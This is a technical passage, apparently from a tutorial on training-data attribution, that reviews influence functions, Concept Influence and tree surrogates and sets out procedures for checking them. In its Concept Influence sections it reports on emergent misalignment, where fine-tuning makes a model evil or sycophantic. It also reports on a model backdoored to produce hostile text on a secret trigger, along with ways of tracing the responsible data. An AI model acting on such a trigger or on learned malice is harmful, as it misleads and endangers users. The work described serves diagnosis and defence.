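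In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) used features of training examples to explain their influence on language models fine-tuned on maths and programming problems. (Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.) They used EK-FAC to estimate each example's influence on the average log-probability of 100 correct answers. In a Qwen model trained on long worked solutions, hard maths and programming problems helped most with maths, while easy programming problems helped most with programming.

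They then tested this by replacing easy maths problems with harder ones and hard programming problems with easier ones, keeping the total at 17,000, and retraining the model. Its accuracy rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a programming benchmark.

The maths result is weaker than it looks, because the competition has only 30 problems and the model solved six instead of three. The opposite change, which should have lowered the score, also raised it, to 13%. For a larger model, both changes raised the score on the 2025 competition from 13.3% to 23.3%. Some of the gain may therefore come from the new problems themselves and not their difficulty. The programming result fits the explanation better, because the opposite change lowered accuracy to 30.0%.

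Difficulty may also stand in for length, since harder problems usually have longer solutions and a score summed over tokens can grow with length. A surrogate that takes both as inputs could show which predicts influence better. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar point about documents, where a topic, a source or a repeated phrase may be competing explanations of the same influence.

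Like other influence scores, the averages depend on the target. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares influence on the loss for different kinds of text. When the target was scientific text, scientific training examples were strongly overrepresented among the highest scores early in training. Examples from science and engineering were overrepresented among the lowest scores when the target was books or hobbies.

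### Checking labels against retraining

Labels can also be used to test whether influence scores identify the training data a model learned something from. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) marked the training sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction. They trained one language model on all the data and another without the marked sentences, then kept the test items that only the first model got right. The marked sentences, as a group, evidently mattered for those items.

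The researchers then looked at the ten sentences with the highest scores for each item. To cancel out shared wording, they subtracted each sentence's influence on an incorrect version of the test sentence. Up to 86% of the top sentences contained the construction being tested for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". Many of the others were still related. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct, because both require a pronoun that matches "boy".

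They applied the same approach to facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France." For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact mentioned both of its entities (here, Paris and France), and 66% mentioned just one.

The 19% is still far above chance. If 500 of 5 million scored sentences mentioned both entities, a random set of ten would include one of those 500 only about once in a thousand draws. The sentences that mention only one entity may also be relevant. Unless the entity was very common, the second model was trained without those sentences too, so we can't tell from the retraining which kind the model needed.

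About 22% of the top-scoring sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to having scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short sentence. A surrogate fitted to these scores might split on sentence length, which would reflect the scaling rather than the model.

### Networks that predict influence

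Another approach is to train a neural network to predict influence directly from text. *MATES* (2024) gets the influence scores to train it on by taking a single training step on an example and measuring the effect. When a step uses 16 examples, a sparse linear regression separates their effects, much as a datamodel does.

Such a network predicts the same quantity as an influence surrogate, but it can rate a document as highly influential without indicating which property of the document is responsible. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that training such a network still requires computing influence scores with the original model, and that the network's predictions may go out of date as that model learns.

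In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) predict the effect of a whole subset of the training data. Their method adds up the scores of individual examples, then applies a penalty when the examples push the model in similar directions. The penalty helps account for the fact that a group's influence is not the sum of its members' influences. For a language model with 50 million parameters, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.17 for TracIn. They call the method a surrogate, but its inputs are compressed internal states of the network, which are no more readable than embedding coordinates.

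These predictors can still help produce a readable description. Once a network has scored a large corpus, one can fit a small decision tree that predicts its scores from topics and formats. The tree would describe the network's predictions instead of measured influence.

### Tracing influence to part of an image

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) ask which pixels of a training image matter for the prediction on a test image. The question has an exact answer in a linear model, because a training example's influence on one prediction is proportional to $r\,(v^\top x)$, which is the sum of $r\,v_jx_j$ over the features $j$.

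For neural networks, they start from the angle between two gradients:

$$S(z,z_{\text{test}})=\cos\left(\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\right).$$

The score $S$ is high if a training step that improves the model on $z$ would also improve it on $z_{\text{test}}$. Differentiating $S$ with respect to each pixel of the training image gives a map of where small changes to the image would affect the score most. To reduce noise, the method averages the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of the image.

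The map depends on the test image. If a training image contains a person and a dog, the map highlights the person when the test image shows a person, and the dog when the test image shows a dog.

Bacha and George also tried influence functions but preferred the cosine, partly because influence functions tend to select the same unusual or badly fitted images for many test images. However, the cosine ignores the gradient's length and therefore, in logistic regression, the size of the training residual. It therefore measures similarity more than the effect of removing an example.

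To test the maps, the researchers trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and chose 50 test images. For each test image, they took the 20 images with the highest scores from the remaining 10%. They kept only the most influential pixels of each of these images and replaced the rest with the dataset's average. They then trained the network on the masked image, which they call retraining although it is only one extra step, and measured the change in the test loss.

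| Share of pixels kept | Change in test loss, most influential pixels | Change in test loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The influential pixels helped more than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60% of pixels. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat 1,000 pairs as independent when the pairs involve only 50 test images. Oddly, 10% of the pixels helped more than 50% did. Masking may have affected the result, since a partly masked image looks unlike anything in the training data. A patch of the same size around the object would have been a harder baseline to beat than scattered random pixels.

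One of the method's two suggested uses is to explain errors. When a network misclassified a sheep as a dog, the most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian that looked like the sheep and one of a dog and a sheep together. In the second image, the map highlighted the dog.

The other use is to find misleading cues in the training data. Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of every training image of a sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network then often classified sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM, a common method that highlights the important parts of a test image, highlighted the sheep because the test image contained no square. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and the maps for those images highlighted the square.

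Training feature attribution traces influence from a region of a training image instead of the whole image. It is not a surrogate, because it doesn't predict influence from features. Someone still has to look at several maps and notice that they all highlight a red square. A surrogate could find that pattern if the data had a column for red squares, but people would add that column only if they already suspected the square mattered, for example after seeing the maps.

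### Tracing influence to part of a text

Text is easier to divide, because sentences have meanings of their own. Kou and colleagues define the influence of a sentence $s$ in a training example $z$ as the example's score minus its score without the sentence:

$$I(s)=I(z)-I(z\setminus s).$$

Kou and colleagues used another language model to label sentences by what they do in a worked solution, such as checking for errors or trying a second approach after reaching the right answer. Removing these second attempts, which critics have called wasteful overthinking, lowered the influence scores for both maths and programming. When the researchers deleted these attempts from the training data and retrained the model, its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on a set of 500 maths problems and from 33.8% to 32.0% on programming. The deletions also made the solutions shorter, so deleting the same amount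 of other text would be a useful comparison.

With these labels, the method describes influential sentences, rather than whole examples, by their features. Abandoning a failed strategy had a particularly large average influence on maths, and dividing a problem into smaller goals had more influence on programming.

A score for each token is even easier to compute, because the loss of a text is the sum of its tokens' losses. In maths solutions, the highest-scoring tokens were often words such as "However" and "Therefore", while in programming they were mostly headings and syntax. These scores count a token only as something for the model to predict and leave out its effect as context for later tokens.

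### Concept Influence

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) changes the influence target instead. When the target is the loss on one test response, the highest-scoring training examples often merely share its wording. Someone who wants to know why a model gives malicious answers cares more about the malice than about one particular answer.

Inside a neural network, each layer represents an input $x$ as a list of numbers, its activations $a(x)$. A concept direction is a vector $v$ of the same length, chosen so that

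$$f_v(x)=v^\top a(x)$$

is high when the input has some property, such as malice. The direction can come from a linear classifier trained on the activations. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many components, of which only a few are active for any input.

Concept Influence puts $f_v$ in place of the test loss:

$$I_v(z)=-\nabla f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

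A positive score means that giving the training example more weight would strengthen the concept on the test input. Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but they interpret high scores as a sign that an example strengthens the concept, which is correct only if the minus sign is included.

The method still needs test inputs. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model, then averaged the gradients over up to five of the responses that most strongly showed the trait.

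### From an influence function to a projection

Computing these gradients is slow, so Kowal and colleagues derive faster versions. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, and let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The chain rule gives $\nabla f_v(x_{\text{test}})=J(x_{\text{test}})^\top v$ and $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=J(z)^\top g$. The simplification then has four steps:

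1. Replace $H$ with the identity matrix, which leaves $-v^\top J(x_{\text{test}})\,J(z)^\top g$.
2. Replace $J(x_{\text{test}})\,J(z)^\top$ with the identity matrix too. The score becomes $-v^\top g$ and no longer depends on the test input.
3. Assume that training moves the activations from those of the model's own answer $y'$ towards those of the training answer $y$. Replacing $-g$ with this difference gives Projection Difference, $v^\top\left[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\right]$.
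4. Leave out the model's own answer. This gives Vector Filter, $v^\top a(x,y)$.

The last step can greatly change the ranking. Suppose one training answer has a concept value of 2.0 and the model's own answer has 1.9, while for another example the values are 0.6 and −1.0. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, but Projection Difference ranks the second higher because the model already gives answers like the first.

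Vector Filter measures how strongly an example expresses a concept, so it is a feature of the example. It no longer measures influence, because it doesn't involve any change in the model. One could compute it for several named concepts and use the results as inputs to a surrogate.

Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | What it computes for each training example | Time |
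|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | The concept's value for the training answer | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | The same value minus that for the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | The estimated effect on the concept's value for test responses | 1,170 seconds |
| Influence function | The estimated effect on the loss for test responses | 1,161 seconds |

The times for Concept Influence and influence functions exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real difference in time is larger. The two projections also work before any fine-tuning, because they only need the original model.

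### Removing the influential examples

To compare the rankings, Kowal and colleagues used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and maths solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. Another language model rated how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100. They then removed the training examples with the highest or lowest scores and retrained the model.

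For this model and trait, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Removing its highest-scoring examples made the model less evil, and removing its lowest-scoring ones made it more evil. The projections did better than ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, which are close to the evaluation questions. On the maths mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. This fits the derivation, since a wrong sum needn't sound evil even if training on it makes the model worse.

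Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the score was about 1 with all the data and roughly ten times as high with a selected subset. But half of the whole dataset is harmless, and a good ranking leaves that half out. It would be better to compare the selected subset with a random sample of the harmful examples, because that would show whether the ranking also puts the most harmful ones at the top.

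Other methods sometimes did better than Concept Influence. When the trait was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, Projection Difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Vector Filter did best when Kowal and colleagues filtered a dataset of real conversations, 2–3% of which were toxic. A model trained on the 5% of the data that Vector Filter rated safest followed instructions as well as a model trained on all of it, and had an evil score of 0.8, compared with about 2.3 for the model trained on everything.

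### Grouping by sparse autoencoder features

Concept Influence ranks training examples by their influence on a concept instead of a loss, but the ranking doesn't describe the influential data. To describe it, Kowal and colleagues use a separate step. They run the training examples through a sparse autoencoder, record which features are active in each, and add up the influence of all the examples that share a feature.

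This step describes influential data by its features. Each feature defines a pattern with a single condition, such as "the feature for conspiracy theories is above 0.1". For one response about taking revenge, the top patterns by Concept Influence involved slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime, while the top patterns by ordinary influence functions included legal terms, tax relief, and cooking.

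The autoencoder was trained on a Gemma model, but the model under study was Qwen. The features therefore describe how Gemma represents the text, not which concepts Qwen used. They can still be valid descriptions, just as a topic label can predict influence even though it comes from outside the model.

Concept Influence measures changes in an activation and influence functions measure changes in a loss, so comparing the sizes of their scores means little. Kowal and colleagues mention that the top feature under Concept Influence scored almost 2,000 times as high as the top feature under influence functions. In a better test, they removed all the examples that shared the top features and retrained the model. Concept Influence again had the larger effect on the evil score, mainly when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

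The groups are not very specific, however. The top 20% of features by Concept Influence covered 70% of the training examples. Adding up scores favours common features, so a rare feature can rank below them even if its average influence is much higher. Gopher avoids this by dividing a pattern's influence by its support, which would be easy to do here too.

Sometimes nobody knows which concept to look for. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a model to produce hostile text whenever a secret trigger appeared. They compared its internal features with those of the original model and used the new ones as concept directions. The training examples containing the trigger ranked near the top, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946 (1 is perfect). The method identified which examples to read but did not describe the trigger in words.

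### Similar text and influential text

Some systems offer "training data attribution" that doesn't measure influence. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a language model designed to be interpretable. They cut its training data into about 11 billion short passages, and a separate network turns each passage into an embedding. To attribute an output, the system searches for passages with a high cosine similarity. The search uses neither Steerling-8B's gradients nor retraining, so it could return a passage that had no effect on the model.

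The researchers report that the search finds a passage's own entry among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows the search is accurate, but not that the passages it returns influenced the model.

Similarity can still be a good way to find relevant data. In the grammar experiment, a keyword search was perfect at finding sentences with reflexives, while the best influence estimates reached only 30%. But it took retraining to show that the model had learned from those sentences.

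Steerling's labels are the more useful part of it for a surrogate. Madsen and colleagues trained a network to assign 33,732 labels, mostly topics, to the passages. To test whether the topic names make sense to people, they showed annotators the words most typical of a topic and asked them to rate how well different names fitted, from 1 to 5. Machine-written names scored 3.98 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. In an earlier round, however, 17% of the responses rated the words themselves as too incoherent to form a recognisable topic. Someone who computed influence scores for a sample of these passages could fit a small tree to the scores with the labels as inputs, and most of its splits would probably be readable.

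## Checking whether the surrogate can be trusted

A tree with readable splits can still be misleading if the influence scores are wrong, if the tree fits them badly, or if a slightly different sample of examples would produce a very different tree. Each problem needs its own check, because a tree can fit incorrect scores perfectly and come out the same every time it is refitted to them.

### How random seeds hide the effect of one example

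Suppose a model's predicted probability for some case varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing a certain example lowers that probability by 0.001 on average. If we compare the average of $R$ runs with the example and $R$ runs without it, the difference has a standard error of $0.01\sqrt{2/R}$. $R$ must reach 800 before the effect is twice the standard error. The 800 runs on the full data can be reused for every example, but testing each further example takes another 800 runs without it.

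Taking absolute values also makes noise look like an effect. With one run on each side, an example with no effect would still score about 0.011 on average, eleven times the real effect above. Averaging over more test cases doesn't help, since every case contributes a positive number. It is better to average the signed changes over seeds before taking absolute values.

Not every model has this problem. *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes attacks that infer private information by comparing a model before and after one record changes. The random seed made no difference for logistic regression, because training always reaches the same minimum. For a neural network, the attacks succeeded less often when the two models were trained with different seeds.

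For neural networks, *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise often dominates the influence of single examples. Random starting parameters caused more variation than random batch composition, and larger networks increased both. Larger datasets reduced the variation, but mainly because each example then had little influence.

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show in *f-INE* that a small change in training order can change an influence score. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of one class between runs. The same image received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn each selected quite different sets of influential examples from seed to seed.

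They propose treating influence as a hypothesis test, in which an example is influential if one can tell from a model's output whether the example was in the training data. When outputs are roughly normally distributed, this gives a score $\mu$, the effect of removing the example divided by the standard deviation between runs. In the case above, $\mu$ is only 0.1. Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of runs, so they estimate it from the gradients within a single run. Their consistency test varies the order of the data, but a single run has only one set of starting parameters, and the 2023 study found that starting parameters cause more variation than data order.

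An average over seeds can also hide important differences between training examples. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the other raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. Both have the same average influence, but someone who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from removing the second. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) look for examples that change the distribution of outputs, including examples that leave its mean unchanged.

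Averaging scores over seeds may be unsuitable for investigating a deployed model. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes how a newly trained model would behave on average from how one particular model would have behaved with different training data. Someone investigating a deployed model usually wants to know the latter. *MAGIC* holds the random choices in training fixed, so the outputs change only when the weights of the training examples do. A surrogate fitted to these scores describes one model, rather than the training procedure that a surrogate fitted to averages would describe.

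### The dispute over influence functions

Influence functions avoid retraining, but in deep networks their estimates may not match the results of retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested this on networks of increasing size. They began with a network small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with retraining when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

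For larger networks, they compared the scores of the 40 highest-scoring training examples with the results of retraining. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. With only 40 examples, 0.22 is hard to distinguish from zero. Results on CIFAR-10 were better but uneven, and some networks did better without weight decay. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15.

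The ImageNet result may reflect the retraining as much as the influence functions. Basu and colleagues measured the effect of removing an example by training the finished model for two more passes without it. When they did the same with all the examples included, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. Such a change can easily exceed the effect of removing one of 1.2 million images. They suggest testing groups of examples at this scale.

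For the smallest of these image networks, they found that the estimates matched retraining well for the most influential examples, but much less well for examples around the 30th percentile of scores. This matters for a surrogate because it is fitted to all the scores, including those that researchers don't usually check. Tan and colleagues, for instance, compare their newer estimator with retraining for the 30 most influential examples. That is a good way to test whether an estimator can find influential examples, but it gives little evidence about the other scores, which a surrogate tree also has to describe.

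Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that the estimates match retraining poorly but dispute what this means. They trace the mismatch to five causes:

- Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while the influence function starts from the trained ones.
- The damping term keeps the estimate close to the trained parameters.
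- Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The influence function extrapolates linearly.
- The calculation with the inverse Hessian is approximate.

In their experiments, the first three causes accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues regard these as differences between two questions, and only the last two as errors. They define a quantity that influence functions do estimate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters

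$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_i D_i\!\left(\hat y_i(\theta),\,\hat y_i(\hat\theta)\right)\;-\;\frac1n L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the trained parameters and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction for example $i$ has moved (for squared error, it is the squared difference). The network has to fit example $z$ less well while keeping its other predictions and its parameters nearly unchanged.

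The table shows how well influence functions predicted the change in test loss on handwritten digits, for each way of measuring that change. Each cell gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation first, then the rank (Spearman) correlation.

| Change measured by | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
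| Retraining from the trained parameters | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the PBRF row clearly differs from the other two. They chose the examples at random, which probably helps explain why LeNet does worse here than in the tests by Basu and colleagues. Basu and colleagues chose the highest-scoring examples and found a rank correlation of 0.51.

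The two papers agree on the main fact, that influence functions poorly predict the effect of retraining in many networks. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is still good enough for finding mislabelled examples. A tree fitted to the estimates could then describe which examples the trained network would have to change most to "forget", but it would not be good evidence about which data a new network needs.

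Later work has done more to clarify the theory than to show whether influence functions are reliable in practice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive influence functions from changes in the distribution over training runs, without assuming a convex loss. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) gives each score an interval that should contain the true leave-one-out influence. A surrogate could use these intervals to give uncertain scores less weight. But the basic version of the intervals is too wide to be informative for neural networks, so the paper measures distances between examples in another way. Sindlinger and colleagues still list sensitivity to retraining noise and failure to capture group effects among the reasons to doubt influence functions in language models.

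Random noise makes influence scores harder to predict from features, so it tends to lower the surrogate's fidelity, but a systematic error can raise it. For example, if an estimator understates the influence of high-leverage examples, the error depends on their features, and a tree can learn it. Fidelity can't reveal such an error, so checking for it requires some retraining, which needn't take long for a small model. In *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026), which attributes the predictions of a model for the Ariel space mission, computing all influence scores took 75 seconds. Retraining without each example in turn would have taken about 24 hours, but 25 retrainings took just over a minute. To check a surrogate, one should spread these retrainings over all the leaves of the tree instead of using only the examples with the top scores.

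### Measuring how well the surrogate fits

Let $I_i$ be the influence of example $i$, $\hat I_i$ the surrogate's prediction, and $\bar I$ the mean score. Over examples that the surrogate was not fitted to, the held-out $R^2$ is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(I_i-\hat I_i)^2}{\sum_i(I_i-\bar I)^2}.$$

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a surrogate that predicts no better than the mean. It can be negative, which usually means the tree has fitted noise.

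Rank correlation compares only the order of the predicted and actual scores. Overlap compares the top of the two rankings. If $A$ contains the 50 examples with the highest actual scores and $B$ the 50 with the highest predicted scores, their Jaccard similarity is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the sets share 25 examples, it is 25/75, or 0.33.

A small tree makes the last two measures harder to interpret because it gives the same prediction to every example in a leaf. If the best leaf holds 80 examples, the tree gives no basis for choosing 50 of them, so it is simpler to report what share of the top 50 the whole leaf contains. Rank correlation can also understate how useful a tree is. Suppose a tree perfectly separates the most influential 5% of examples from the rest but does not order the examples within each group. Its rank correlation is only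 about 0.38, even though it is nearly ideal for finding influential data.

$R^2$ has the opposite problem, because a few extreme scores can dominate it. If 99 of 100 examples have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other has a score of 10, that one example accounts for about 92% of the variance. A tree that isolates only that example has an $R^2$ of about 0.92 on the examples it was fitted to, much as the split at $x>6$ did with six points. If the data are divided and the extreme example falls in the part used for fitting, the same tree has an $R^2$ of about zero on the held-out part. Cross-validation holds out each part of the data in turn, so the result at least doesn't depend on a single division.

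Replacing the scores with their ranks reduces the extreme example's share of the variance to about 3%. The tree then has to fit the other examples, but the gap between the two lowest scores counts as much as the gap between 1 and 10. Logarithms preserve more information about size, but they also stretch the differences among tiny scores, so 0.001 and 0.01 are as far apart as 1 and 10. Both methods make the tree's fit depend more on low scores, which are the most likely to be noise.

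Whether to use the original scores or their ranks should depend on what the tree is for. To find the few examples that matter most, it makes sense to keep the original scores and check the top leaf separately. Ranks are better for describing the data as a whole. Deleting the extreme scores would be a mistake, because they are often the reason for doing an influence analysis. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) did exclude extreme outcomes from their regression datasets in *Interpreting Random Forests*, but that is reasonable when comparing general methods.

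Ordinary and rank correlation can differ widely. Bae and colleagues found that, for LeNet, the estimates had an ordinary correlation of 0.93 with the PBRF but a rank correlation of 0.52. We would expect this if the estimates got a few large effects right but put the small ones in the wrong order. Basu and colleagues prefer rank correlation because users mostly want influential examples in the right order, but reporting both takes little extra work.

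How well a surrogate appears to fit also depends on which examples are used to measure the fit. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows that methods for explaining one prediction fit their simple models to very different sets of nearby cases, and that two popular methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. An influence surrogate may have a high $R^2$ over all examples only because it separates two classes with very different influence scores. Computing $R^2$ within each class would show whether it also explains differences between examples of the same class.

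Noise in the scores limits the $R^2$ that any surrogate can reach. One can estimate this limit by computing the scores twice with separate sets of seeds and correlating the results. If the correlation is 0.5 and the noise is unrelated to the features, about half the variance in either set is noise. Even a perfect surrogate would then have an $R^2$ of about 0.5, so an $R^2$ of 0.45 would be close to the best possible. Averaging the two sets raises the limit to about 0.67.

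Sometimes the noise is related to the features. A network might happen to fit one kind of image badly in one run, which would give all images of that kind high influence-function scores. A tree could predict these scores well on held-out images but describe only that run. The safest test therefore uses both new examples and new seeds.

### Comparing the tree with shuffled scores

A tree-fitting algorithm nearly always finds something to split on. To measure how much it finds by chance, we can shuffle the scores, as in a pattern search, and fit trees with the same settings to a few hundred shuffled copies. Shuffling keeps the distribution of the scores but removes their relation to the features.

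In the extreme example, the baseline shows that 0.92 is weaker evidence of a good fit than it looks. If a numerical feature has a different value for every row, two cuts can isolate any single row, so a two-level tree could explain over 90% of the variance in almost every shuffle of those 100 scores.

The baseline also shows which features the algorithm is biased towards. Mairhöfer and colleagues explain that the standard tree algorithm tends to choose features with many possible cut-offs, because they offer more chances of a good split. If age provides the first split in 40% of the shuffled trees and gender in 2%, a first split on age in the real tree is weaker evidence that the feature matters than a first split on gender would be.

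It is best to shuffle the scores before joining them to the feature table, because this reveals sorting mistakes like the one in the cervical cancer code, which shuffling after the join would miss. If the code has such a mistake, every shuffle gives the same tree.

A conditional inference tree, one of the 12 methods that Mairhöfer and colleagues compared, has a related built-in check. Before each split, it tests whether any feature is associated with the quantity it predicts, correcting for the number of features tested. If it finds no association, it stops. Otherwise, it looks for a cut-off. Testing for an association before looking for a cut-off reduces the preference for features with many values. This check doesn't replace the shuffled baseline, which covers the whole tree and the steps before it.

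### Why trees change when refitted

A small change in the data can decide which of two similar features a tree uses, as with the penguins' body mass and flipper length. Every later split depends on that choice, so the whole tree can change.

*Influence functions for CART* (Poggi, 2011) measured how much ordinary classification trees change when one training example is removed. For a tree trained on 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not, 163 of the removals changed how the tree grouped the data, and the changes were small. A tree that predicted the county of 143 cities around Paris from their residents' incomes was much less stable. In that tree, 44 of the removals changed the number of leaves, and in one case the tree lost three leaves.

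The cities tree had less data, and its features overlapped heavily. Six of the seven were averages, quartiles and deciles of the same income distributions, and two combinations of the seven captured over 95% of their variation. In the email data, two messages shaped the tree more than most because the cut-off for the word "remove" lay halfway between their values. Exact cut-offs in an influence tree are just as arbitrary, so readers shouldn't take a rule such as "above 18.5 years" as a threshold in the model.

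Two trees can use different features and still pick out nearly the same examples, so comparing the groups they form is more useful than comparing the names of the features. One common measure is the Rand index, the share of all pairs of examples that are either in the same leaf in both trees or in different leaves in both. But it can be misleading when the influential group is small. If two trees each separate 50 of 1,000 examples from the rest, and the two groups have no examples in common, the Rand index is still 0.82. The Jaccard similarity of the two groups is more useful here, because it is zero when they don't overlap.

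A surrogate can also match a model's predictions well but rely on different features. Mairhöfer and colleagues tested surrogates for random forests' predictions on 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 real datasets. In one simulation, where the outcome depended on an interaction between two features, the method that best matched the forest's predictions was poor at matching the features it used. In two others, the method that best matched the forest's features matched its predictions worst. They did not measure how much each surrogate changes when refitted, and recommend this for future work.

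Their settings would also need adjusting for influence scores. For most of the tree methods, they required each leaf to contain at least 10% of the training data. This makes trees more stable but would prevent a tree from isolating the most influential 5% of examples.

### A checking procedure

For an ordinary tabular dataset, the checks can go in this order:

1. Train the model with several seeds and compute the scores for each. Average the signed scores, and correlate two halves of the runs to estimate how much is noise. If the scores come from influence functions, retrain without a sample of examples from across the range.
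2. Give every training example an identifier and use it to join the scores to the features. Check a few rows by hand.
3. Set aside about a fifth of the examples before choosing the tree's depth or transforming the scores. Keep near-copies, such as several records of one patient, on the same side of the division.
4. Fit the tree, and report $R^2$, rank correlation and the share of the most influential examples in the top leaf, all on the held-out examples.
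5. Shuffle the scores and repeat the whole fit, including any choice of depth, a few hundred times. Report how often a shuffled tree does at least as well as the real one.
6. Bootstrap the tree: draw as many rows as there are in the fitted part, with replacement, and refit. Record the first split each time, and how often each example lands in the top leaf. Using scores from a different seed in each round includes the noise from training as well.
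7. For each leaf, report the number of examples, the median score and the range of the middle half.

The last step prevents one example with an extreme score from being mistaken for a pattern across a group. A leaf with 40 examples and a mean of 0.8 might contain 40 scores between 0.7 and 0.9, or 39 scores of 0.3 and one of 20. Only the first set of scores supports a rule about the whole leaf.

Results over several seeds should also be reported with their spread. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) does this for a different kind of score, each image's contribution to a measure of how a network memorises data. Wrongly labelled images were only 39.7% of the images tested but made up 94.4% of the top 100 across five seeds. The spread was 1.9 points, which shows that the pattern doesn't depend on one lucky run.

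Repeating step 1 for every example is infeasible for large neural networks. One can instead remove all the examples in a leaf, retrain with a few seeds, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random examples. This tests the leaf's examples as a group, and a group's effect is easier to distinguish from noise than a single example's.

### What low fidelity means

If the tree fits badly, you can look for the reason by checking whether scores from different seeds agree and whether a more flexible model, such as boosted trees, can predict the scores from the same features.

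| Result | Likely reason for the tree's poor fit |
|---|---|
| Scores from different seeds disagree | Noise hides most of the influence |
| Scores agree, but the flexible model also predicts them badly | The features leave out what makes examples influential |
| Scores agree, and the flexible model predicts them well | There is a pattern, but a small tree can't express it |

More seeds may solve the first problem, and a deeper tree or better-chosen inputs, such as the residual, may solve the third. The second result is a finding about the model and its data, because it shows that influence depends on something no simple rule over these features captures. An example may be influential because it has an unusual combination of values, or because of something nobody recorded, as with the communities whose influence only made sense once the state was known.

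In that case it is better to report that the tree failed than to interpret its splits. The individual scores may still be reliable, so one can read the most influential examples and look for a property that could become a new column. A tree with a low overall $R^2$ can also still have one good leaf. If nearly all of 30 held-out examples in a leaf have high scores and the same group appears in most bootstrap trees, the rule for that leaf is worth keeping even if the tree explains little about the other examples.

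## Whether a surrogate explains why the model relies on the data

A surrogate can pass every check so far and still only describe which examples have high scores. The penguin tree in *Influential Instances*, for example, splits on bill depth, and it is tempting to argue from that split like this:

1. Penguins with deep bills have a high influence on the model.
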